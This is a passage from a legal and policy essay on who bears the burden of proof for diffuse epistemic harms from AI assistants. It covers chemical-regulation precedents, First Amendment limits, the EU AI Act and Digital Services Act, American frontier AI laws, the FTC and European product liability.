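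Both rulings let an agency act on a risk without waiting for certainty, and Stevens accepted that OSHA could choose cautious assumptions when it interpreted the evidence. But EPA had examined the evidence on lead and judged the risk significant, whereas OSHA had relied on an assumption instead of making that judgement. OSHA later did the analysis and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, but workers had weaker protection until then.

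An agency generally cannot move the burden of proof to producers by its own policy. The legislature has to do it, and its choice of words still matters. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA rule that lists two forms of PFAS as hazardous under the law on cleaning up polluted sites, which covers substances that "may present substantial danger". The court interpreted those words without deferring to EPA, since the Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024. It still held that a possibility of danger is enough if the risk is "serious and real, not hypothesized" (Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS* (2026)).

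Precautionary wording in a law does not guarantee that regulators will act before harm is proved. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. EPA relied on those words in 2009 when it found that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which led to limits on emissions from vehicles. In February 2026 it repealed the finding, arguing mainly that the act does not authorise it to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. Health and environmental groups sued.

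### Ways of dividing the burden

Several legal devices place part of the burden on the producer without requiring full proof of safety before sale.

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The state must justify each listing. A business that wants to omit the warning must then prove that exposure from its product is low enough. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Private citizens can sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on an agency's budget or politics.

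The default under Proposition 65 is mild, because a product that hasn't been proved safe stays on sale with a warning. But the warnings can mislead. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had failed to prove that acrylamide, which forms during roasting, posed no significant risk in coffee. The next year California exempted coffee after concluding that drinking it poses no significant cancer risk.

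The requirement to prepare an environmental impact statement imposes only a burden of production. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the effects of major projects before approving them, but an agency that does this properly may still approve a harmful project. Under United Nations guidelines from 1987, which Weeramantry quoted, such studies should cover cumulative and long-term effects and list gaps in knowledge. American practice has become narrower. In a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. A similar rule for AI would leave out many of AI's effects on people who never use it.

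A moratorium can exempt some activities, such as research. Commercial whaling has been under an international moratorium since the 1980s, but the whaling treaty lets each country issue its own permits to kill whales for science. Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under one programme that used these permits before the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the programme did not qualify for the exemption. A research exemption lets people keep learning during a moratorium, but an independent body should decide what counts as research.

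The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed assurance bonds in 1990. Before starting a risky activity, a company would deposit a sum equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage it might do. The company would earn interest on the deposit and recover the money as it showed that the damage was smaller than estimated or had not happened. If damage did occur, the bond would pay for it.

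Suppose the AI assistant's maker has to post a $2 billion bond. It borrows the money at 8 per cent and the bond earns 5 per cent, so the bond costs it $60 million a year. If a $40 million study would persuade the regulator to halve the bond, the company would save $30 million a year and recover the cost of the study in 16 months. It would have a reason to look for evidence even while sales continued.

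| Device | Who supplies the evidence? | Who loses if it falls short? | What happens meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65 | The state for the listing, the business for low exposure | The business | Sale continues with a warning |
| Impact statement | The agency approving the project | Nobody, if the study is adequate | The project waits for the study |
| Moratorium with exemptions | Whoever wants an exemption | Whoever wants an exemption | The activity stops, except for exempt uses |
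| Assurance bond | The producer | The producer, up to the value of the bond | The activity continues |

Bonds suit damage that an inspector can see. American coal-mining companies post them to guarantee that they will restore the land, and an official can check whether they have. With a diffuse epistemic harm, the regulator might never know whether to return the money. Someone would also have to estimate the worst-case harm in advance, and a large bond could keep small companies out of the market.

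### Default assumptions

Regulators also have to make assumptions where evidence is missing, and these can settle a case without any formal change in the burden of proof. Toxicologists often know the effects of high doses but not of low ones. They may assume that harm is proportional to dose, so only a zero dose is harmless (the linear no-threshold model), or that exposure below some threshold is harmless. Bogen points out that this choice can change risk estimates by orders of magnitude.

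Suppose a trial found that using an AI assistant for five hours a day lowered scores on a test of how well people check claims by 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose also that a typical user spends half an hour a day on it. Under the linear model, the typical user loses 0.02 standard deviations, enough to leave about a million more people unable to recognise a crude fake. If the regulator instead assumes that the first hour is harmless, the estimated loss is zero. The evidence is the same in both cases, and few researchers could afford a study large enough to show which assumption is right.

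Even the linear model may not be cautious enough. Studies of lead have found no safe threshold, and the first few micrograms seem to do more harm than the same amount added later. But with AI, light use might help people and heavy use harm them.

In a 1983 report known as the Red Book, a National Academy of Sciences committee wanted agencies to state such assumptions openly, and to keep the scientific question of how large a risk is separate from the political question of what to do about it. Bogen thinks that chemicals and radiation policy are both now moving away from this approach. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model for radiation and to adopt fixed limits by November 2026. In 2021, the commission had rejected petitions to abandon the model, and Bogen notes that the order cited no new evidence.

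EPA's deputy administrator has also told the agency to stop using its Integrated Risk Information System, which had assessed the dangers of individual chemicals for nearly forty years. The agency's policy offices will make those assessments instead. This gives the officials who decide whether to regulate control over the assumptions behind the assessments, though it does not by itself make any assessment wrong.

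Bogen concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". This is much closer to the truth for small, slow effects than where good evidence exists, where it is too strong because a large enough study can overturn an assumption. A law on epistemic harm would therefore need to say who chooses the assumptions and what evidence would change them, as well as who bears the burden of proof.

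Bogen also acknowledges that restricting AI raises a legal concern that limiting chemicals such as lead or benzene does not. Because AI systems produce and summarise information, restrictions on them can affect free expression.

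## How does free speech law limit what AI producers can be made to prove?

If an AI assistant makes people worse informed, it does so largely through words that they read and accept, whereas lead damages a child's brain whatever she believes about it. In the United States, that difference can reverse the burden of proof. Under the First Amendment, a government that restricts speech because of its content must usually justify the restriction in court. Courts would probably strike down a law that made a company prove its assistant's answers harmless, but a law that only made the company supply evidence would have a better chance of surviving.

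### Licensing before publication

Film censorship is the nearest American precedent for premarket approval of speech. In Maryland in the early 1960s, nobody could show a film until a board of censors had licensed it, and the board could refuse any film it thought obscene or likely to corrupt morals. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, tested the law by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without asking the board. *Freedman v. Maryland*, an MTSU encyclopaedia entry, describes the movie as an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution. The state admitted it would have licensed the film, but prosecuted him anyway, and a court convicted him.

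In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed an exhibitor's conviction and held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court, and the court must then decide quickly. Maryland had instead required the exhibitor to sue and persuade the judges while the film stayed off the screen. This took six months in the only reported case whose length the Court knew. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censorship board's refusal to license a film in every reported case, although exhibitors presumably appealed only when they expected to win.

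The Court relied on *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), in which California had made veterans seeking a tax exemption prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. In *Speiser*, the Court had reasoned that people who must prove their speech lawful will also avoid lawful speech that would be hard to defend. An AI company with the same burden might make its assistant refuse every question about vaccines, including those it would have answered correctly.

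In *Freedman*, the Court accepted that a state may require exhibitors to submit all films in advance. The exhibitor can therefore bear part of the burden of production while the state bears the burden of persuasion. The default rule allows only a brief wait, so a review as long as the FDA's reviews of tobacco products would be far too slow.

American law allows some licensing of speech. The Supreme Court has allowed the government to license broadcasters because frequencies are scarce, but that reason doesn't apply to AI assistants. In 2002 the Court held that *Freedman*'s safeguards do not apply to permits that have nothing to do with what people say, such as Chicago's permits for large events in parks. That exception might cover a required test of an assistant's security against hackers, but it almost certainly would not cover a test of whether the assistant's answers mislead people.

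### Who bears the risk of uncertain evidence?

In 2005, California banned the sale of violent video games to children, with fines of up to $1,000. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that games are protected speech and applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test. That test requires the state to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary.

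California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children. It argued that legislators could predict a link from competing studies, as the Court had let Congress do in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. The Court replied that *Turner* applied a milder test, intermediate scrutiny, because the rule in that case did not depend on content. Under strict scrutiny, the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", so ambiguous proof is not enough.

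The evidence was also weak. Most of the studies were correlational, and the effects they found were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". A leading researcher admitted that the effects were about the same size as those of violence on television, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced them too. California had not restricted cartoons, so the Court doubted that the state's real aim was to prevent harm.

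An AI regulator could answer the objection that the evidence shows only correlation, since randomised experiments have shown that an AI can raise belief in conspiracy theories. The other objections would be harder to meet. When researchers limited an AI's responses to human length and speed, it persuaded people no better than well-coached debaters, whom nobody proposes to restrict. The Court also wrote that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal, and a diffuse harm consists of such small changes.

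*Brown* also conflicts with the threshold calculation based on the costs of error, which can justify a restriction when the probability of harm is only 16 per cent. The Court refused to let legislatures restrict a new category of speech by weighing its value against its social costs. A 16 per cent chance of harm would fall far short of satisfying strict scrutiny.

Justice Alito agreed that California's video game law was invalid but urged caution, because the effects of a new technology may "become apparent only with time". The majority answered that studies of the technology had failed to show harm. That answer works for effects that appear within minutes of playing a game, but not for effects that take ten years. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell suggest that the majority may have demanded too much of social science evidence. Even so, in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment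 Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) values the decision as a barrier against lawmakers who would weaken protection for each new medium.

The same doubtful evidence can be enough to justify a restriction if the speech is unprotected. In 1968 the Court upheld a ban on selling certain sexual material to minors, because the material was obscene for them and the legislature's belief that it was harmful "was not irrational". The evidence of harm needed to justify restricting AI output therefore depends largely on whether that output counts as protected speech.

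### Is AI output speech, and whose?

An AI model has no constitutional rights, but the people who make and use it do. At a NetCaucus (2026) panel in Washington, Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice described three kinds of rights. Users have a right to receive information, even from a source with no rights of its own, just as Americans have a right to read Aristotle. People also have a right to use tools for speech, so a state cannot get around the First Amendment by taxing a newspaper's ink. Developers, in turn, make expressive choices when they select training data or decide how firmly a model should disagree with its user.

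The users' right is the strongest of the three because no one has to identify a human author for each sentence. The Supreme Court recognised such a right in 1965, when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda sent from abroad. The developers' claim is harder to assess. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not.

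The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere to produce a better balance of views. It did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

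*Moody* also placed a burden on the companies. Anyone who wants a court to strike down a whole law must show how it works across its full range of uses, and the Court sent both cases back because nobody had done so. Masnick (2026) reports that the Florida case was still heading for trial in June 2026, five years after a judge first found the law unconstitutional.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protects speech whether or not the speaker is human. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech (Mintz 2025). But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output (MTSU).

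Conway's ruling is weak authority for either side. It came early in the case, and Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* emphasises that it applied only "at this stage". The case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway got the question wrong. Other courts now face it. In October 2026, a widow argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, which alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

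Courts seem likely to treat a chatbot's answers to most ordinary questions like a book or a film. If they do, *Freedman* and *Brown* will apply to rules about what those answers may contain. But many rules for AI companies don't concern the content of answers.

### Truth, design and disclosure

Rules about truth or viewpoint are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, because false statements do not lose protection just because they are false. The state can punish fraud and defamation, but those involve more than falsehood, such as a victim or a dishonest gain. In the conspiracy theory experiments, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments removed most of the harm. A company is free to give its model that instruction, but if a law required it, an official or a judge would have to decide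 which arguments were accurate.

Laws against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people, have already had setbacks in court. In September 2026, a federal judge found that a state law on election deepfakes violated the First Amendment, and ruled for a political committee accused of breaking it (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). In October, an appeals court temporarily suspended a Minnesota law against tools that make fake nude images of identifiable people while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it. A lower court had refused to suspend the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The suspension doesn't settle whether the law is valid. Fake nude images have victims who can come forward, an advantage that a law against a diffuse harm would not have.

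Rules on design have done better in court. A California law stops platforms from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to suspend it, finding that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had "failed to show" that their feeds were expressive. He considered an algorithm's prediction of what will interest a user a calculation rather than a message. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that recommending a post is as much an editorial choice as removing one. The objection has force, because editors also try to guess what readers will like.

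Companies have also failed to defeat some lawsuits over design. A Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

A rule against training an assistant to flatter its users could count as regulating either design or speech. If the company trains the assistant to produce whatever users rate highly, the flattery resembles Davila's feeds, because it results from predicting what people like. But Barthold considers a model's willingness to disagree an expressive decision. If a court agreed with him, the state could not presume harm and make the company disprove it, the way the FDA in effect does with flavoured e-cigarettes.

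A rule meant to protect people's habit of checking AI answers might be easier to defend, because people can lose that habit whether the answers are left-wing or right-wing, true or false. Requiring AI producers to offer a button that hides the answer until the user has tried the problem would not favour any message. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would still have to show that the harm was real, but the court would give some weight to the legislature's predictions.

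Disclosure duties are usually even safer from First Amendment challenges. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the duty is justified and not too burdensome. It reasoned that the law protects commercial speech mainly because consumers benefit from the information. The same reasoning suits AI, since the best argument for protecting AI output also rests on the interests of the people who receive it. A court has refused to suspend California's law requiring AI companies to disclose what they train their models on, and xAI has appealed (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

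But the state can lose disclosure cases too. In 2018 the Supreme Court blocked a notice California required from unlicensed pregnancy centres, because the state had not proved it was justified. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content, because it forced them to give opinions on a contested question. In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

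| Duty on the assistant's maker | Likely treatment in an American court | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prove before release that its answers will not mislead people | Very likely to fail | It resembles film licensing with the burden reversed |
| Give only true or balanced answers | Likely to fail | Officials would judge truth or balance |
| Remove or add a design feature | Uncertain | The feature may be an expressive choice |
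| Run a specified test and report the results | Likely to survive | The measure may be contested or too costly |
| Report how the assistant harms public debate | Likely to fail | It forces the company to give an opinion |

The yearly study of users' checking habits belongs in the fourth row, as long as the law specifies what to count. The company would report that users checked, say, 1.9 doubtful claims a week, and could still argue that the number does not matter. A vague duty to assess "epistemic harm" would belong in the last row, so the lack of an agreed measure is a legal problem as well as a scientific one.

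### Europe's test of necessity and proportion

European governments must also justify restrictions on speech, but they have more freedom to impose them than American governments do. Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". The state must give relevant and sufficient reasons, and the restriction must be proportionate to its aim. Unlike the test in *Brown*, this one lets judges weigh the harm against the value of the speech.

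A restriction on speech can fail when the science is uncertain. After makers of household appliances complained, a Swiss court ordered Hans Ulrich Hertel to stop claiming that food from microwave ovens endangered health. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him in 1998, although he held a minority view. The court considered it especially unreasonable to allow only accepted ideas on a subject where certainty was unlikely.

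Article 10 expressly allows states to license broadcasters and cinemas, and European courts have accepted some severe restrictions. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld a temporary ban on RT France, a channel funded by the Russian state, during the invasion of Ukraine. EU law also requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks to public debate, a duty that would be hard to defend in California after the 2024 ruling. European courts would therefore not reject an approval system for AI assistants merely because it is a licence, but a government would have to explain why a milder measure, such as disclosure, was not enough. Verfassungsblog (2025) predicts that the American debate over AI speech will matter in Europe too.

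### The danger of licensing knowledge

Constitutions can be amended, so the more basic question is whether a state should have the power to control AI output at all. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that a government with this power could distort how people understand the past and present. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration (EFF). On this view, a law meant to protect collective knowledge could damage it more than AI assistants would.

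The argument holds even if the agency is honest. Suppose it approves one answer to each of 1,000 disputed factual questions and is right 95 per cent of the time. Every assistant then gives the same 50 wrong answers. Without the agency, suppose five rival assistants are each right only 92 per cent of the time, and so give 80 wrong answers each. If their mistakes are independent, someone who asks all five and accepts the majority's answer will be wrong on only about five questions. The agency's mistakes would also be harder to discover, because no assistant would give a different answer that might make people doubt the official one.

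The rivals' mistakes may not be independent, which would weaken this argument. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, and most people probably consult only one assistant. If all five make the same mistakes, asking them all still leaves 80 wrong answers, and the agency does better. Licensing is most dangerous where sources are diverse, and a few similar assistants may already have reduced that diversity.

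One reply is that private control carries a similar danger to state control. Barthold lists developers' choices as a reason to protect them, but his list also shows how much a few companies decide for hundreds of millions of people who never voted for them. In *Turner*, the Supreme Court accepted that government may stop private interests from restricting the flow of ideas through "physical control of a critical pathway of communication". The European Court of Human Rights went further in 2012, holding that states must prevent a powerful group from dominating broadcasting. The case also showed the danger of state control, because Italy had granted a company a television licence in 1999 and then left it without frequencies for almost ten years.

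AI companies have less power over speech than the state does, because they cannot fine or imprison someone for publishing elsewhere, and their users can leave. But concentration among a few companies makes state control easier, since an official who wants to suppress an idea has to pressure only those few. Requiring companies to share data with independent researchers would reduce their control over the evidence without giving officials a say in the answers, as long as the government did not choose the researchers.

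## Who bears the burden under AI law now?

No AI law in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 requires a company to prove, before release, that its assistant does not harm people's knowledge or reasoning. Several laws require large AI companies to supply evidence about certain risks, but the companies can usually keep selling their products until an authority or an injured person proves a case against them. The EU requires some companies to assess risks to public debate, while the main American laws on advanced AI are about catastrophes.

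### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as marking exams, screening job applicants and deciding who receives welfare benefits. Before selling such a system, a company must assess its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test its accuracy and document the results. For most of these uses, the company then certifies the system itself, so it must produce evidence but doesn't have to persuade an outsider, much like a company registering a chemical in Europe.

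Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws.

A general assistant mostly falls outside the high-risk list, because the list depends on what a system is intended to do. One entry covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but an assistant that shifted votes by accident would not qualify. The act also bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An authority would have to show that harm, and it would be hard to call a drop from two claims checked a week to 1.9 significant.

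Separate duties cover the general-purpose models behind assistants. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company may try to rebut this presumption. If it fails, it must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand safeguards if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission therefore bears the burden of persuasion, but it can act on evidence of a risk, as the American government did with leaded petrol.

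Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to analyse four risks, one of which is "harmful manipulation", meaning using a model to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Before release, a company must judge the risks acceptable and send the EU's AI Office a report, but it doesn't need the office's approval. Experiments on persuasion fit this part of the code well, but a loss of checking habits doesn't, because nobody plans it. The code also tells companies to look for other systemic risks, so a company could study this loss, but it has considerable freedom to decide that the risk isn't systemic.

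Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that European law focuses on whether AI output is correct and overlooks wider epistemic harm. They warn of a paradox in which people trust a more accurate assistant more and so check it less. Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers out of 100 wrong and users catch half of the errors, leaving them with five false beliefs. If a better model gets only four wrong but users catch just a tenth of its errors, they are left with 3.6. They are better informed about what they asked, but they may also have become worse at judging other sources, and a rule based only on accuracy would not account for that harm.

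### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms and search engines, comes closest to covering diffuse epistemic harm. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). Because foreseeable effects count, a company cannot leave out a risk just because nobody has proved it. Under Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* (2022), the company must also assess risks before it deploys any feature likely to have a critical impact on them.

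On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest the label.

Lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves web pages but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is open. They note that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only a fraction of ChatGPT's total there. But OpenAI must also assess "related systems",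 and they see a case that the chat function is one. The scope matters for users' checking habits because answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web may come with no links to follow.

Under the DSA, the company produces the evidence and an independent auditor reviews it. The company chooses the auditor, but auditors sometimes disagree with their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub's auditor rejected the company's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

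If the evidence is inconclusive, the service stays available. The Commission must find a breach before it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) says the threshold for banning a service is very high and essentially requires a refusal to remove illegal content. An assistant is therefore very unlikely to be banned for harm to civic discourse alone.

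But the breach could be a failure to assess a risk properly. The Commission would then have to show that OpenAI's study of civic discourse was inadequate, which is much easier than showing that ChatGPT had damaged civic discourse.

The existing reports suggest that companies can meet the duty to produce evidence while providing little. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) examines the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in late 2025. The companies listed many safeguards but gave no baseline figures, no measured outcomes and no comparison with what would have happened without those safeguards. They blamed most risks on "bad actors", such as foreign propagandists, and said little about their own ranking systems. They also treated civic discourse mainly as a matter of election disinformation.

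Liberties and EPD are campaign groups that set their own benchmarks, but it is easy to check that the figures are missing. After the first round of reports, the groups warned that such gaps could shift the burden back to the Commission, which would then have to request the information itself. Companies also have little guidance from the EU on what is expected of them, as the first official overview of the reports, by the Commission and national regulators, deliberately set no standard for judging them.

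Scott and Jahangir found that generative AI appears throughout the 2026 reports. Google added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos that was. We therefore can't tell whether the labels reach most viewers of these videos or very few.

### Opening company data to researchers

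The DSA also lets outside researchers collect the evidence that companies leave out. Since 29 October 2025, vetted academics studying systemic risks or a large service's safeguards have been able to request the service's internal data. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can request data that is already publicly accessible.

Internal data could solve one of the hardest problems in studying AI, the lack of a comparison group. Companies constantly run A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to random groups of users. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of conference notes, reports that researchers have asked for the results. Suppose the assistant's maker gave a random 1 per cent of its 300 million users a version that displays sources more prominently. That group would contain 3 million people, and detecting an effect of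 0.02 standard deviations takes about 78,400 in total, split equally between two groups. The company could tell from its logs whether people who saw this version opened the sources more often, but not what they did after closing the app.

Access has been slow. By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said at the conference Bruns attended that regulators had approved none. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote the same month that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. These accounts conflict, and AlgorithmWatch may only have applied for access.

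Tech Policy Press' *Time to deliver* calculates from the rules that even a successful application can take 175 working days, or close to nine months. By then, the company may have replaced the model the applicant wanted to study. Applicants must also guess what data a company holds, because companies' published catalogues are still superficial. They need a separate application for each platform, which makes it harder to study the combined effect of several assistants.

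The Commission can enforce these duties and has already fined X, partly for obstructing access to public data. But researchers still bear the cost of the study, and a company that has never measured its users' checking habits has no data on them to share.

### American laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the act lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

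The act does not count lost knowledge as an injury, so if a million more people became unable to recognise a crude fake, that would not be an incident of this kind, however much damage eventually followed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

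All three laws impose a burden of production but don't require the company to persuade anyone that its model is safe. A company may sell its model if it publishes a framework and follows it, and a state that thinks the company has broken the law must prove the violation. The laws could still help with epistemic harm indirectly, because once a state has auditors and a system for receiving reports, its legislature could extend them to cover epistemic harm more easily than it could create them from nothing.

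Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the burden of proof on the producer, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would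 start after 18 months.

An approval system can protect only against harms that the approver examines. The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, called for assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A regulator created to stop dangerous models would probably look first at weapons and cyberattacks. If the regulator refused a model because of how its answers affected people's beliefs, the refusal would face the free speech limits on licensing.

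### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, already has a broader power to act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has to prove every part of that test, and the product stays on sale in the meantime.

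The test suits a diffuse harm in one respect. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. But the FTC was mainly concerned with money, health and safety, and it excluded trivial or speculative harms. If the assistant led each of its American users to waste $5 a year on products they would once have checked, the FTC could add up the losses. A decline in checking that caused no identifiable loss would be much harder to fit under the test.

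Deception law is a more promising route for some claims. Under a long-standing FTC policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim before advertising it. If the assistant's maker advertised that daily use sharpens people's judgement, it would need evidence beforehand. The company could avoid this duty by not making such a claim.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Such an investigation moves much of the burden of production to the companies, which must hand over records before the FTC has proved anything. None of these reported subjects suggests that the agency is looking for a gradual loss of knowledge or skill.

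### Product liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the company was careless.

Suppose a man follows an AI assistant's instructions for mixing cleaning products and the fumes injure his lungs. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once he establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

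He might still lose, because the directive does not count information itself as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a severe skin reaction. The court held, under the old directive, that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether an AI assistant's answer resembles the column or a machine malfunction.

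A user who has only lost the habit of checking cannot rely on these presumptions, because the directive does not cover that harm. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. A court can attribute each of these losses to one person and value it in money. The directive leaves out purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination, which other laws may cover. A narrow list makes sense because producers must pay even if they took all reasonable care. If the list included "being less well informed", any user of a search engine, newspaper or television channel might have a claim.

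In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, sees both directives as part of a shift towards easing the claimant's burden of proof. But the AI Liability Directive would have left national law to decide which kinds of damage count, so it would not by itself have helped people with a diffuse harm.

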